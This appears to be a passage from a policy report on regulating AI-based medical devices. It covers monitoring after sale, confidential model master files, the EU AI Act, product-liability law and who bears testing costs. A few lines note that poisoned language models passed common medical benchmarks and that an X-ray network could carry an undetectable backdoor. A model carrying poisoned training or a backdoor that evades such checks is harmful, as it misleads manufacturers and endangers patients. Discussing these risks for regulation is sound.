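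The paper also describes three ways to monitor a device on the market. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) sets them out:

- Periodic re-benchmarking, in which the manufacturer repeats tests and compares the results with thresholds it set in advance.
- Clinician review of a sample of real inputs and outputs.
- Monitoring for degradation, to catch drift caused by new kinds of patients, new data or changes to the underlying model.

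Re-benchmarking is the most direct check on a supplier's update, because it tests the old and new models on comparable questions. Clinician review can find problems that nobody thought to test for, but it is slow. If clinicians read 200 of the assistant's conversations each month and 1 in 200 contained a dangerous answer, they would see no such answer in more than a third of months. Monitoring also matters for the X-ray tool, whose weights never change by themselves but whose performance could degrade if a hospital buys new X-ray machines. This is a reason to doubt the device industry's suggestion that locked models may need no monitoring after sale.

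FDA is also considering whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before launch covers one model version in one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted and costs the manufacturer less before it has any revenue. It is right about versions, because a study of last year's model provides little evidence about the one now answering patients.

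Lenz is more sceptical that the trade will happen. FDA has said in earlier guidance that evidence gathered after sale could fill some gaps, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to act on that. Some of the monitoring ideas may also need new legal powers. Monitoring finds a bad answer only after a patient has read it, so how much protection the trade would give depends on how quickly a manufacturer can notice a problem.

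### What a nightly test can and cannot catch

In October 2024, Innolitics asked FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to detect unannounced changes to a cloud supplier's model.

Suppose the discharge assistant answers 92% of test questions acceptably, and its maker runs 500 fresh questions each night. Even if nothing changes, the score will vary by luck. Its standard deviation is

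√(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

The maker wants a false alarm on only 1% of nights, so it sets the alarm threshold at about 89.2%, which is 2.33 standard deviations below 92%. That gives three or four false alarms a year, which a small company can investigate.

If the supplier then updates the model and its true accuracy falls to 88%, the standard deviation of the nightly score becomes about 1.5 points, and the score lands below the alarm threshold of 89.2% about 79% of the time. The test works well for a drop of this size, because the chance of an alarm within two nights is about 96%.

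The nightly accuracy check works badly for rare, serious errors. Suppose an update raises the share of answers that could seriously harm a patient from 0.1% to 0.5% and changes nothing else. If the app answers 10,000 questions a day, the number of these answers rises from 10 a day to 50. But overall accuracy falls only from 92% to 91.6%, and the alarm sounds on fewer than 3% of nights, hardly more often than it would without the update.

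The maker could count serious errors separately. In 500 questions it would expect 0.5 of them before the update and 2.5 after. To keep false alarms below 1%, it would have to set the alarm at four in one night, a count reached on only about 24% of nights after the update. If it pooled a week's questions, it would expect 3.5 serious errors before the update and 17.5 after, and an alarm set at nine would catch the change about 99% of the time. But by then patients would have spent a week with the worse model. It might be better to aim most of the 500 questions at situations where a wrong answer is dangerous, such as chest pain or a double dose, because a given rise in errors there would show up sooner.

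These figures assume that someone marks every answer correctly. Nobody will pay clinicians to mark 500 answers a night, or 182,500 a year, so another language model would have to do most of the marking. Innolitics has proposed this, with a model also writing the test questions. The manufacturer then needs to keep the marking model at a fixed version too, or it won't know whether an alarm reflects a change in the app or in the marking model.

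The maker also has to find new questions for each night's test. Repeating the same 500 would let it detect smaller changes, because the results would no longer vary with the choice of questions. But it would learn nothing about failures outside those 500, so a mixture of fixed and new questions is probably best.

### What a model standard could require of suppliers

After a device is sold, a model standard could help its manufacturer most by making suppliers more predictable, which would reduce most of these difficulties. The simplest requirement would be for the supplier to give each version its own name, never reuse that name for a different model, and identify the version in every reply. The rule should cover the filters, hidden instructions and routing as well as the weights, since their combined effect is what reaches the patient. The supplier already has this information, so complying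 should take little extra work.

A standard could also set a minimum notice period and specify which changes require notice, though the second is harder. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current AI governance frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly specifying when a supplier must disclose a change or repeat its evaluations. They propose triggers based on a model's capabilities, on measured shifts in its behaviour, and on changes to particular components. A supplier could apply the component trigger without any medical knowledge. Shifts in behaviour are more relevant to patients, but a general test might not detect that advice on heart failure had become worse.

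Support periods would give manufacturers time to move to a new version. A standard could require a supplier to state on release how long it will run a version, and to keep the old one available for, say, a year after its replacement appears. Running old models uses expensive hardware, so suppliers would presumably charge for it or offer fewer versions. Some might make these commitments only to customers who pay for a medical service, or only in a confidential file submitted to FDA. The university group couldn't promise any support for its X-ray network, but the company could manage without it.

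A standard that certifies models has a timing problem because each certificate covers only one version. If an evaluator takes four months and the supplier retires each version after eighteen, the certificate is useful for at most fourteen months. A manufacturer that waited for the certificate and then spent eight months on its own testing and clearance would have six months of sales before it had to start again. The evaluator could assess new versions faster by repeating only the tests that a change was likely to affect, but it would have to trust the supplier's account of what had changed.

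A certificate for the X-ray network would last much longer, because it would describe a file with a known hash, and the company could still be using that file in ten years. The company's customers would have different X-ray machines by then, so it would need to test its tool on them, but nobody would have to evaluate the university's network again.

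## How confidential information about a model can reach the regulator

Both policy options depend on facts that suppliers often keep secret, such as what was in the training data and how the model tends to fail. A supplier can publish these facts in a model card, give them to a manufacturer under contract, or send them to the regulator in confidence. FDA raised the confidential option in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices and called it a Foundation Model Device Master File.

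### What public model cards leave out

A model card takes the least work of these channels, because the supplier writes it once and manufacturers, FDA reviewers and hospitals can all read it. But the supplier decides what to include, and usually nobody checks it.

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani, Yang and colleagues (2024) analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Suppliers filled in the training section most consistently, while the limitations and evaluation sections were among those they most often left empty. If the university group's card followed this pattern, the X-ray company could tell FDA how the group trained the network, but little about where the network fails.

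Large commercial suppliers are often most secretive about training. A team led from Stanford University compiles the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores these suppliers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. New questions and newly included companies may explain some of the fall. The suppliers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models after release.

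In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The wide gap suggests that companies withhold most of this information for business reasons rather than technical ones. But the index measures general disclosure, so a supplier could score well without publishing anything about how its model handles questions on heart failure.

With an online model, outsiders also generally can't confirm that the card describes the version answering patients' questions.

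### Disclosure under contract

A supplier can disclose more to a manufacturer under a contract with a confidentiality clause, and the manufacturer can act on that information. Suppose the supplier tells the discharge assistant's manufacturer that the model tends to lose track of early messages in long conversations. A patient who mentions breathlessness at the start and asks about diet 20 messages later might get only diet advice. The manufacturer could test for this, limit the length of conversations, or use ordinary software to store every symptom the patient reports.

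The manufacturer can also include the information in its application to FDA, which keeps trade secrets confidential. The manufacturer should check that the contract allows this, because a broad confidentiality clause could forbid it.

Contracts work badly for small manufacturers, which have little to bargain with. They also make a leak more likely as the supplier shares confidential information with more companies. If each company has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among 50 companies that year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. A supplier with many device customers might reasonably prefer to tell one regulator instead.

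### How a Foundation Model Device Master File would work

FDA already runs a Device Master File programme for companies whose products or processes go into someone else's device. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc explains the idea with a similar arrangement for drugs. The maker of a gel capsule may not want to share its ingredients or process, but FDA needs to know them when it assesses a drug that comes in the capsule.

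For an AI model, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. The supplier sends FDA a confidential file about the model. It does this voluntarily, and it does not have to apply to sell a device.
2. The supplier authorises a particular manufacturer to refer to the file.
3. The manufacturer refers to the file in its own application, so it doesn't have to supply facts that, as WSGR points out, it may not possess.
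4. FDA's reviewer reads the file alongside the application. The manufacturer does not see it.
5. If the reviewer has a question about the file, FDA asks the supplier. This is how existing master files work, and a file for a model would presumably work the same way.

One file could serve every manufacturer that builds on the same model, so reviewers would no longer get a different partial description of the model with each application.

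FDA would also accept files from platform providers, such as the cloud companies that host other firms' models. A host can change how a model behaves, so if the discharge assistant used a language model through such a host, the reviewer might need files from both the host and the model's developer to understand what produces the answers.

A file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that manufacturers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. The discharge assistant's maker would need to run the same benchmarks and clinical checks on its finished app, though the reviewer could better judge whether the maker had chosen the right ones.

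The idea of a master file for a model predates the discussion paper. Innolitics reports that when it asked FDA for early advice on its first foundation-model project in 2024, FDA suggested in its minutes a master file for a model used as a component of another company's device. Lenz thinks the paper's ideas for the period before sale mostly fit FDA's existing processes. FDA leaves the question of legal authority open, but a supplier could probably try to submit a master file now.

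Formal policy may take much longer. Covington notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents years later.

### What the file would contain

FDA's suggested contents overlap heavily with the documents that suppliers are asked to write under China's model standard. The table combines the lists from Hall Render and Innolitics. Its other two columns are rough judgements about the discharge assistant.

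| Proposed contents | What the manufacturer could do with the information | Supplier's reason to keep it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Very little, since it can't change the model | Strong, because competitors could copy the design |
| Origin of the training data | Check whether its test questions were in the data | Strong, because the data is valuable and may attract copyright claims |
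| Supported uses, known limits and failures | Test for the failures and design around them | Weak, apart from embarrassment |
| Results on health benchmarks and for patient subgroups | Decide which patients and topics need the most testing | Weak |
| Safeguards | Find out which harmful requests its own filters must catch | Moderate, because attackers could exploit the details |
| Commitments to give notice of updates | Schedule its own testing and submissions | Almost none |
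| Availability of audit logs | Know whether it can reconstruct what happened after a complaint | Almost none |

The information the manufacturer needs most is mostly information the supplier has the least reason to keep secret. A supplier could keep its architecture and data sources in the confidential file and tell its customers nearly everything else. But the proposal, as the law firms describe it, would not require this split, and a cautious legal department might put everything in the file.

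A company that wants to open a Type V drug master file with FDA, the category for information that fits none of the others, must first send a letter of intent. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) explains that, under draft guidance, the company should state in the letter what the file will contain and why the information could not go into an application. If FDA asked model suppliers the same question, they would have to defend each secret separately, and would find it hard to argue, for example, that a promise of 90 days' notice before an update is a trade secret.

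After a workshop in May 2024, FDA's drug centre has asked for comments on using confidential Type V files for models that support generic drug applications, according to FDA's notice. These models can, for example, simulate how the body absorbs a drug. They are used for much narrower tasks than a language model, so a reviewer can more easily decide whether the evidence in the file covers the proposed use.

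### Risks the manufacturer may not read about

Suppose the supplier had written in its file, but not told customers, that its model loses track of early messages. The reviewer of the discharge assistant would then know about a danger that its maker did not. ISO 14971 requires the maker to manage risks, but the maker can't manage one that is described only in a document it isn't allowed to read.

The reviewer could help indirectly by asking the manufacturer to test whether the app still acts on a symptom after 30 messages. FDA can request a test without revealing why it wants it, and a sensible manufacturer would see the request as a sign of a possible problem. If the app failed, the manufacturer could fix it. But this depends on the reviewer noticing the line in the file and seeing why it matters for this app. It also makes the reviewer responsible for part of the risk analysis, which is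 the manufacturer's job.

The problem is worse once a device is on sale. FDA ordinarily reads a drug master file only when an application refers to it. If files for AI models worked the same way, the supplier could add a newly discovered failure to its file a year after the discharge assistant was cleared, and FDA might not read it until the next application. Meanwhile, the app's maker would keep selling the product without knowing about the failure.

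Existing master files for materials mostly avoid this problem because the manufacturer can manage the risks without the confidential information. A company that makes catheters from a supplier's plastic, for example, gets a data sheet with the plastic's properties and processing conditions, and it tests the finished catheter for toxicity using established methods. FDA reads the plastic's recipe in the master file to check for dangerous ingredients that the tests might miss. The plastic should also stay the same from one batch to the next.

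No established set of tests covers everything a language model might say to a heart failure patient, so knowing how the model fails matters more than knowing a plastic's recipe. The device maker can do without the model's architecture, just as it can do without the recipe, but the comparison with materials does not extend to the list of known failures.

Rules for drugs offer two better precedents. In the United States, the holder of a drug master file must notify every company authorised to refer to it when the contents change. Each company then knows to ask about the change or to retest, even if it can't see the details. In the European Union, the supplier of a drug's active ingredient can split its master file into two parts. The drug company reads one part, which contains what it needs to take responsibility for the product, and only the regulator reads the other.

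A two-part file would suit AI models. The part open to manufacturers would contain known failures, subgroup results, update commitments and a general description of the safeguards. The closed part would contain the architecture, the detailed data sources and anything that would help an attacker. Suppliers would still argue about what belongs in each part, since a detailed account of a failure can show how to cause it. In most cases they could describe the failure without giving the exact wording that triggers it.

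### Whether suppliers would file

In Question 25 of its discussion paper, FDA concedes that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A supplier would give a regulator a list of its product's weaknesses in return for sales to device manufacturers. Those sales are probably a tiny share of revenue for a large language model company.

A master file could save suppliers some work. Suppose a supplier needs 60 hours to answer each manufacturer's questionnaire and 600 hours to prepare a master file. Filing would then save time once the supplier has more than ten customers, not counting the hours spent keeping the file current. But a supplier that ignores questionnaires saves no time by filing, and information from these suppliers is the hardest to get.

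Competition wouldn't necessarily help either, because manufacturers would know only that a wholly confidential file exists. A supplier with alarming subgroup results could advertise its file as prominently as a supplier with excellent ones, since FDA would not grade the files. If manufacturers could read the files, they would favour suppliers with good results and be suspicious of those that disclosed nothing.

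Innolitics prefers a more open approach, in which suppliers compete by putting the information FDA wants into their public model cards. It argued in 2024 that suppliers who publish summaries of their training data make their customers' devices easier to clear. This seems right for information that is embarrassing but not secret, though a supplier is unlikely to publish more than it has to about training data that is already the subject of a lawsuit.

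Public listing might also discourage some suppliers. In its article on drug files, Covington warns prospective holders that some information about a file becomes public. If FDA published a similar list for AI models, competitors could see which suppliers were pursuing medical customers. This is probably a minor worry for most suppliers, and some would benefit from the publicity.

According to RAPS, the responses FDA received by the October deadline gave widely differing advice. Several prominent ones address who should be accountable for a finished device, which affects how useful a confidential file would be. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association called for manufacturers to be accountable and for FDA to regulate by clinical function and risk, not by the underlying technology.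 A file that reviewers can consult but that doesn't authorise any device is compatible with both positions, though it leaves the manufacturer accountable for a model whose file it can't read.

Groups representing healthcare providers want FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that the makers of the tools are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The discharge assistant's maker is better placed than a ward doctor to evaluate it. The maker is also better placed than the model's supplier to evaluate the finished app, but not the language model inside it.

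The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. The same process could produce a common template for master files, so that a reviewer could compare two suppliers' subgroup results without first working out how each defined the groups.

FDA could strengthen the incentive to file, without making the file compulsory, by telling manufacturers that an application will need more testing if it has neither a file nor equivalent information from the supplier. Manufacturers would then have a reason to choose suppliers that file and to press others to do so. St John Lynch and colleagues similarly advise assuming the worst when documents are missing. The extra testing would fall first on manufacturers whose suppliers had no interest in filing. If only two or three suppliers filed, many devices could share the same model and its faults.

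None of this would do much for the company that makes the X-ray tool. FDA's proposal concerns generative devices, and a university group that has moved on has no reason to open a file with the agency. The group gave its network away, so it probably has few secrets beyond the patient-data terms of its agreements with hospitals. A complete public model card would help the company more.

### The written agreement in the EU AI Act

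The EU's AI Act relies on disclosure to the manufacturer. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, here the device manufacturer, to have a written agreement with any company that supplies components for the system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the manufacturer needs to comply with the Act.

This avoids the main weakness of FDA's file, because the company responsible for the risks receives the information. It also gives a small manufacturer a legal reason to insist on getting it. The supplier of the discharge assistant's language model couldn't offer only its standard terms if they left the manufacturer unable to comply.

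The Act doesn't specify what the supplier must reveal if the two companies disagree. According to its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, suppliers should help without compromising their intellectual property or trade secrets, so a supplier could still refuse to describe its training data in detail. The Commission's AI Office may recommend voluntary template contract terms, which would leave small manufacturers with less to negotiate.

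Suppliers that release components to the public under a free and open-source licence don't need an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The university group would be exempt if its licence qualified, because its network only processes X-rays. The Act encourages such groups to write model cards but doesn't require it. The discharge assistant's supplier could not use the exception even if it released its weights openly, because its model is general-purpose.

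The Act also lets authorities request confidential documents from suppliers of general-purpose models. Those documents go to the AI Office and national authorities, but the notified body that assesses the discharge assistant and decides whether it can carry the CE mark would not automatically see them.

A medical device that a notified body has to assess generally counts as high-risk under the Act if it is an AI system or contains AI as a safety component. Both example products would count as high-risk, because EU device law puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment above the lowest risk class. Under the 2024 text, the high-risk rules for such products apply only from 2 August 2027, so in December 2026 device manufacturers as such do not yet need the agreement.

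The AI Act's requirement for a written agreement may never apply directly to medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for products such as medical devices until as late as August 2028. In December, as part of a revision of device law, it also proposed moving medical devices into the part of the Act where most high-risk duties, including the written agreement, do not apply directly. The discharge assistant's maker would then have to get the same information through its ordinary supplier contract, with only the bargaining power it has now.

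## Who bears the liability and the cost

If the discharge assistant tells a patient to take a double dose and the patient collapses, somebody has to pay for the injury, as well as for the earlier tests that might have prevented it. Under current device rules, the manufacturer pays for nearly all the testing. The trade association that represents several leading model suppliers does not want the quality system rules to apply to those suppliers.

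### What the suppliers' association wants

In April 2025, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked FDA to clarify the obligations of outside companies whose foundation models are used in medical devices, and to emphasise that the quality system rules do not apply to these companies. FDA already exempts component makers from those rules, so the association was defending that exemption. Four fifths of its roughly 1,200 members are small businesses and startups, but it told FDA that it also represents developers of general-purpose language models.

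The association argued that risk depends on how a device uses the model, so each manufacturer should choose safeguards for its own product. It also pointed out that cloud companies hosting models may not have access to the training data, and concluded that FDA should look at performance results instead. That is a fair point about hosts, but the company that trained the model has the data.

In November, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) wrote to FDA again, this time about generative AI. It complained that no standard protocols exist for proving that these tools are clinically valid, and asked FDA to standardise the evaluation, using international or industry standards where they exist. It suggested that FDA could also set common definitions and thresholds for hallucinations, data poisoning and bias. The association develops industry standards itself and has published five on health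 AI.

The two requests are compatible because the standard tests would apply to devices, and manufacturers would presumably run them. Suppliers would contribute documents they already publish, such as those describing a model's capabilities, known limits and some example results.

Data poisoning is the weak point in this plan. Common medical benchmarks did not detect the models that Alber and colleagues poisoned, so a threshold based on performance alone might also miss poisoned models. Usually only the supplier can check the training data.

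The November letter also discusses hospitals, which often change a generative device's prompts, templates or reference documents after buying it. The association says it is unclear when such changes make the hospital a manufacturer.

### Calls for duties on suppliers

In reply to the April letter, St John Lynch and colleagues argue that when the manufacturer bears all the responsibility, ISO 13485 is not enough unless regulators add guidance on pre-trained models. They disagree with the association less than they seem to, because they ask suppliers for documents only where possible and propose no penalty for a supplier that refuses.

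The healthcare providers' groups that want FDA to hold technology companies responsible go further, but their demand leaves open how the maker of the discharge assistant and the supplier of its language model should divide that responsibility.

In 2024, the World Health Organization issued non-binding guidance on large multi-modal models, which can handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. The guidance distinguishes the developer that trains a model, the provider that builds a product or service on it, and the deployer, such as a hospital, that puts it into use. It recommends that each deal with the risks it can control, and that governments set liability rules for the whole chain so that injured patients receive compensation.

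AdvaMed, the largest association of device manufacturers, has had priorities other than duties on suppliers, although manufacturers might seem to have the most to gain from such duties. In February 2026, it urged the US health department to support consensus standards rather than new "third-party evaluation infrastructures for AI tools" (AdvaMed, 2026). It argued that such standards can guide testing without exposing proprietary methods or raising compliance costs. It would therefore probably oppose compulsory third-party certification of models, but not a voluntary model standard. Some manufacturers also train their own models and would have to carry any new supplier duties themselves.

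### What suppliers' terms leave to the manufacturer

Suppliers can also assign responsibility through their terms of use. Microsoft, quoted by St John Lynch and colleagues, warns that its healthcare models are "not designed or intended to be deployed in clinical settings as-is". A manufacturer that fine-tunes such a model and validates the result is no longer using it as-is. The warning doesn't forbid this, but it doesn't specify how much adaptation would be enough, so the manufacturer has to decide.

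OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, bar customers from providing tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. If the discharge assistant ran on one of OpenAI's models and sent its replies straight to patients, it might breach those terms. An app that showed only answers that clinicians had approved would be more likely to comply.

Commercial software contracts also commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees. If the assistant's maker spends $40,000 a year on the language model and a patient wins $1 million, such a cap would leave the maker to pay at least $960,000.

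### How the new EU directive treats a model

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes a company liable if its product is defective and injures someone, however careful the company was. No contract can exclude or limit that liability towards the injured person. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

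The European Union's directive, *Liability for defective products* (2024), names software as a product. Its recitals say this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The recitals also say that information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. A supplier would probably struggle to argue that a file of weights is also information, because the directive's definition of a component includes intangible items and any digital service that a product needs in order to work. The supplier's service fits that definition well, since the discharge assistant cannot answer questions without its language model.

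If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either company. The company that pays can then try to recover some of it from the other under national law. A liability cap in their contract may limit how much it recovers, because the directive protects only the injured person from such clauses.

The component's maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. Suppose the assistant's app cuts off the last page of a long discharge letter, which records the patient's kidney disease, and the language model gives advice without that page. The model's supplier could reasonably blame the app. If the model received the whole letter and still recommended a dangerous drug, the defence would be much harder to make.

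A warning such as Microsoft's cannot make a defective product safe, according to the recitals, but it may still help a supplier. Courts decide whether a product is defective by the safety the public is entitled to expect, and they consider how the maker presents the product. A supplier could argue that nobody was entitled to expect clinical safety from a research model.

Silent updates are a greater danger for the assistant's maker. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected service within their control, which includes another company's updates if they consented to them. If the maker uses an alias for the model instead of a dated version, a court would probably find that it had consented to the updates.

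Manufacturers have another defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The X-ray company might use this defence if the university's network contained an undetectable backdoor. The company probably couldn't use it for a flaw that the university knew about and never mentioned, because the test is the objective state of knowledge, not what the company knew. The test also takes in the period when the company can still update the tool, so the defence would weaken if researchers published a way to find the backdoor during that time.

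The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. A leak of patient records or a discriminatory result does not by itself trigger liability under the directive, though other laws may apply.

### Proving that a model was defective

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also help a patient who faces excessive difficulties because of technical complexity, provided the patient shows that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The recitals give machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of complexity, and they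 do not require the patient to explain how an AI system works.

Suppose a man sues because the X-ray tool missed his collapsed lung. The company could reply that the tool can only move images up the list, so he waited about as long as he would have without it. That is a good argument about what caused his injury, but it is less useful on whether the tool was defective, because the directive requires courts to consider any failure of a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage". The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example, and a triage tool is at least similar.

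If the court presumed a defect, the company would need evidence about the university's training data to try to rebut the presumption. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so it gives the company no new way to obtain those records. Poor documentation could therefore hurt the company both when it applies to sell the tool and in court.

### Open-source models under the directive

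The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting such software on an open repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market. If a manufacturer builds the software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the software's author, is liable for defects in the software.

For the X-ray tool, this makes the company solely liable, even for mistakes the university made in assembling its images. If the company went bankrupt, an injured patient could not claim compensation from the university under the directive. Countries may set up schemes to compensate people in that position but do not have to.

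A free download from a business is less clearly exempt. The recitals treat software as commercial if it is supplied in exchange for money or, in most cases, personal data, and the directive's definition of a commercial supply includes products that a company gives away. In *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian app developer concludes, with some uncertainty, that the business context probably outweighs a price of zero. The directive would probably apply to a cloud company that released a free model to attract customers for its servers.

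### Which countries have passed their laws

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five with no visible progress, including Spain and Greece.

Germany has since finished. Its parliament voted on 8 October, as Hausding (2026) had announced in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. According to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, it is the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. Austria published a draft in October, but Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament on 4 December.

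In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on the older national law. The new national laws will also differ a little. Reed Smith reports that Finland does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make it easier for patients to show that they face excessive difficulties, and this wording may conflict with the directive.

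Devices already on sale stay under the old rules until someone modifies them substantially. Under the recitals, a substantial software update counts as a new product, so if the X-ray company sold its tool in 2025 and retrained it in 2027 for a new purpose, the retrained version would probably come under the directive.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for AI companies to answer for harm from their models, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discusses how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies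 involved. The outcome of this debate about AI in general may matter less for devices, because the new directive already covers physical injury from software.

### Who can reduce each risk most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the general economic argument that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. That party will then pay for prevention whenever it is cheaper than the accidents.

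For training data, this is nearly always the supplier. Suppose a supplier could find and remove outdated advice on heart drugs from its training text for $200,000. If it doesn't, 40 device manufacturers each spend $30,000 on a filter to catch that advice in the model's answers. Together they pay $1.2 million for a worse result, since each filter lets some of the advice through.

The manufacturer can better manage risks that come from the intended use. The X-ray company can test its tool on patients lying on trolleys because it knows the tool will be used on them. The university would have to guess every possible use of its network, from counting ribs to finding tumours in children, and test them all.

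Some risks are cheapest to reduce if the supplier and the manufacturer each do a little. For example, the supplier could tell its customers, at almost no cost, that its model loses track of early messages, and the assistant's maker could then work around the problem in ordinary software. Neither could do the other's part as cheaply. This supports requiring the supplier to disclose known failures and the manufacturer to act on them. The supplier's duty would be much narrower than responsibility for the finished device.

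The legal default will usually decide who does the work, because forty small manufacturers that each have to accept a supplier's standard terms cannot bargain in any useful sense. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties would agree to give a job to whoever could do it most cheaply, largely regardless of the legal default, but his argument depends on bargaining that costs little.

The EU directive mostly follows this logic. It makes suppliers liable for defects in their components unless the product's design was to blame. But it exempts non-commercial open models, even though the university could have checked its images far more cheaply than the X-ray company can. Lawmakers accepted this to avoid discouraging research. Liability might not have achieved much in these cases anyway, because a group with no money cannot pay for checks or compensation.

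### Whether duties would drive suppliers away

The main objection to duties on suppliers is that suppliers might stop selling to device manufacturers, whose business is worth little to them. This happened with implant materials in the early 1990s. A company called Vitek made jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but only after years of expensive litigation. It then restricted sales of its materials for permanent implants, and so did Dow Chemical and Dow Corning.

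Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. Congress found that suppliers' legal costs could far exceed their revenue from implant makers, and that making suppliers responsible for the safety of finished implants would do more harm than good by driving them out of the market. Under the Act, a supplier of raw materials or components can usually get out of a lawsuit over an implant early. It stays liable if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material failed to meet the specifications in the contract. A court can bring a negligent supplier back into the case after a judgment, for example when the manufacturer can't pay in full.

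The Act covers only implants, so it would not protect the model supplier in either example. Outside the Act, US product liability is mostly state law. Courts generally hold a component supplier liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the product's design and this made the product defective. A supplier that helps a manufacturer fine-tune a model may therefore take on more risk than one that only sells access to it. Many states have not yet settled whether software counts as a product.

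The precedent partly supports the objection, because a large language model company, like DuPont, earns very little from device makers compared with what a series of injury claims could cost it. It could sensibly ban medical use in its terms. But DuPont left the market because of open-ended lawsuits over a product it had not designed. A duty to sign model files, give notice of updates and list known failures has a fairly predictable cost, and nothing in the history of implants suggests that suppliers would leave a market over that.

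Congress still left suppliers liable if they failed to meet the agreed specification. A model standard could serve the same purpose as that specification. A supplier that met the standard and described its model truthfully would be protected from lawsuits over the finished device, while one that concealed a known failure would not. The United States could pass such a law for models, but EU countries could not, because the new directive forbids national laws that limit a company's liability to the injured person.

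The university, by contrast, can't withdraw copies of the X-ray network that people have already downloaded. Heavy duties could still lead other research groups to withhold their next models or license them for research only.

### When a shared assessment pays for itself

A model standard also has to be worth its cost. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody has published good data on what these assessments cost. Suppose an independent evaluation of one model version costs $2 million. Each manufacturer that builds a device on that version would otherwise spend $300,000 on its own assessment, and the shared evaluation saves it 30% of that, or $90,000. The number of devices needed to recover the cost is

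$2,000,000 ÷ (0.30 × $300,000) ≈ 22.2,

so the evaluation pays for itself from the 23rd device on that version. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Cost of the shared evaluation | Saving per device | Devices needed on that version |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 30% ($90,000) | 23 |
| $2 million | 10% ($30,000) | 67 |
| $400,000 | 30% ($90,000) | 5 |
| $400,000 | 10% ($30,000) | 14 |

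The validation studies suggest that the saving may be closer to 10% than 30%, because each manufacturer still has to test its finished device on its own patients. Innolitics had counted only 14 foundation-model devices by May 2026. With so few, a $2 million evaluation of a single model version would probably not have paid for itself in the United States, but it could within a few years if many new devices relied on the same two or three language models.

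Updates make the evaluation cost harder to recover. If the supplier retires each version after eighteen months, all 23 devices needed to recover the cost have to arrive within that time. If each new version needs only a partial evaluation costing $400,000, five devices would be enough to recover it.

The calculation also leaves out the effect on patients. If the evaluation found a fault that would have led to a $1 million claim, only 12 devices would be needed to cover the remaining $1 million. A regulator might reasonably support an evaluation that manufacturers would not buy for themselves.

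Even if an evaluation is worthwhile, someone has to pay for it first. No manufacturer would spend $2 million to save $90,000, and each would prefer to wait for another to pay. If 40 devices used the version, an evaluator could charge $50,000 for each, and every manufacturer would save money. If only ten did, it would have to charge $200,000 each, and no manufacturer would pay. The supplier could pay instead and add the cost to its prices, but then its customers outside medicine might pay most of it.

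### Small manufacturers and models without a funded supplier

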